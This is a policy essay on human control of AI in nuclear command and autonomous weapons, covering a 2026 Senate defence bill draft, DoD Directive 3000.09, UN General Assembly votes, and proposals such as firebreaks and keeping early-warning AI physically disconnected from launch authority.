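Section 1638 is a statement of policy, whereas a draft of the 2027 defence act that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, points out that the draft would still allow AI to select nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The House committee's version is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. When Liang wrote, it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

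The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets requirements for testing and review. In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) adds that autonomous weapons must work as intended, operate within a limited area and allow people to terminate their use. Limiting the area and letting people terminate use would be valuable safeguards for any system with a delayed or automatic trigger. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, so a programme like MonsterMind would not have to meet these requirements.

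On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. That deadline passed on 3 September, and it is not clear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Outsiders would find it hard to judge the effect of a revision, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the current text to specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

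Other documents suggest that policy is moving towards less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026. The doctrine includes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put people on the loop instead of in it. The Pentagon replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements may be accurate, since the Pentagon was describing its current AI rather than future systems.

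CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close much of the gap on decision support, and would also require officials to decide when a program that ranks targets for a human becomes part of a weapon.

### The United Nations votes

The General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23, which Mexico proposed, on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The resolution demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

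The committee vote was 115 to 8. France and North Korea were among the opponents, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. So were Russia and the United States, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Three of the opponents had already endorsed human control of nuclear weapons, which the resolution demanded.

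The Assembly also votes each year on autonomous weapons in general. In November 2025, 156 states supported the resolution in committee, with 5 against and 8 abstaining, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). In October 2026, support rose to 163 states. No treaty has followed, because the negotiations take place under a convention on conventional weapons, and that convention's members decide by consensus. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the members gave experts two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents of binding rules. Even a strong treaty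 under this convention would not apply to nuclear command systems.

At a meeting in early December 2026, 75 states that have renounced nuclear weapons called for complete human control over other states' nuclear arsenals. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, ETV Bharat reported.

### Do the pledges forbid anything leaders would do?

Singer thinks Biden and Xi agreed so easily because neither would ever have let AI decide on a nuclear launch. He calls such measures symbolic and would prefer limits on hypersonic weapons.

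In a comment on his article, a reader accepts that AI is unlikely to decide on a first strike soon. But the reader argues that a leader with an extremely capable AI adviser would surely consult it, and that states may well automate retaliation, since Perimeter set a precedent.

Singer is probably right about the narrow promise that no machine will decide to start a nuclear war. His argument is weaker for retaliation, because leaders who expect to be killed have more reason to delegate it. The votes on resolution 80/23 also suggest that broader promises have drawbacks for the states that make them. France, Russia and the United States opposed the resolution, and they would have had less reason to do so if human control of the whole command system had no drawbacks. They may have objected to the wording or to letting other states set the rules, but either objection implies that they wanted to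 keep some freedom.

Promises to limit AI decision support could also reduce safety. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that an AI tool might help a president with only minutes to decide compare the options, and the civilian deaths each would cause, more carefully than is possible today. A complete ban would lose that benefit. A better rule might let the tool analyse options while people outside the program check the evidence of an attack.

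### Proving that there is no automatic link

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a program launches the missiles. If Russia let American inspectors watch its officers launch a test missile, the inspectors would learn that people can operate the system, but not whether it can also operate without people.

Software makes it harder to establish whether a state's retaliation is automatic. The same equipment may run in a manual or an automatic mode, as a retired Russian general has said of Perimeter, and an operator could change the mode after inspectors left. A state would be equally reluctant to share its code whether it wanted to prove that its retaliation was automatic or that it was not. Even full access to a trained AI model's code would not reveal how the model would behave in an attack.

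*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) proposes keeping AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. This separation is easier to check, because inspectors could see that a person has to carry information from one machine to another, and could seal the equipment to reveal tampering. The state might still have a hidden connection elsewhere, or might restore the link in a crisis, though foreign intelligence might notice the work needed to restore it. Inspections would also show outsiders where the command post is and who works there, which is information an attacker would need for a decapitation strike.

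Kimball's other proposals would make human control more specific:

- "Firebreaks" built into command systems would block any step towards nuclear use that a human had not approved.
- States would not use AI to choose nuclear targets.
- They would report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command.
- Independent auditors would check whether they follow good practice.

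Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) likewise argues that agreements must turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. A firebreak would be useful even if no rival believed in it, because it protects the owner from its own mistakes. Other states could compare reports with their own intelligence, so a false report would carry some risk of exposure. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states start with an easier step, telling one another which features of AI systems they find destabilizing.

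Progress is slow, and Kimball notes that the major nuclear powers have not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice. Domestically, the Senate draft would require a database of failures and near misses and records of how autonomous weapons select targets, but it relies on a Pentagon testing office whose budget the department's latest request would cut by two thirds.

For cyber weapons, inspection is harder still, because the trigger may sit inside the adversary's own network.
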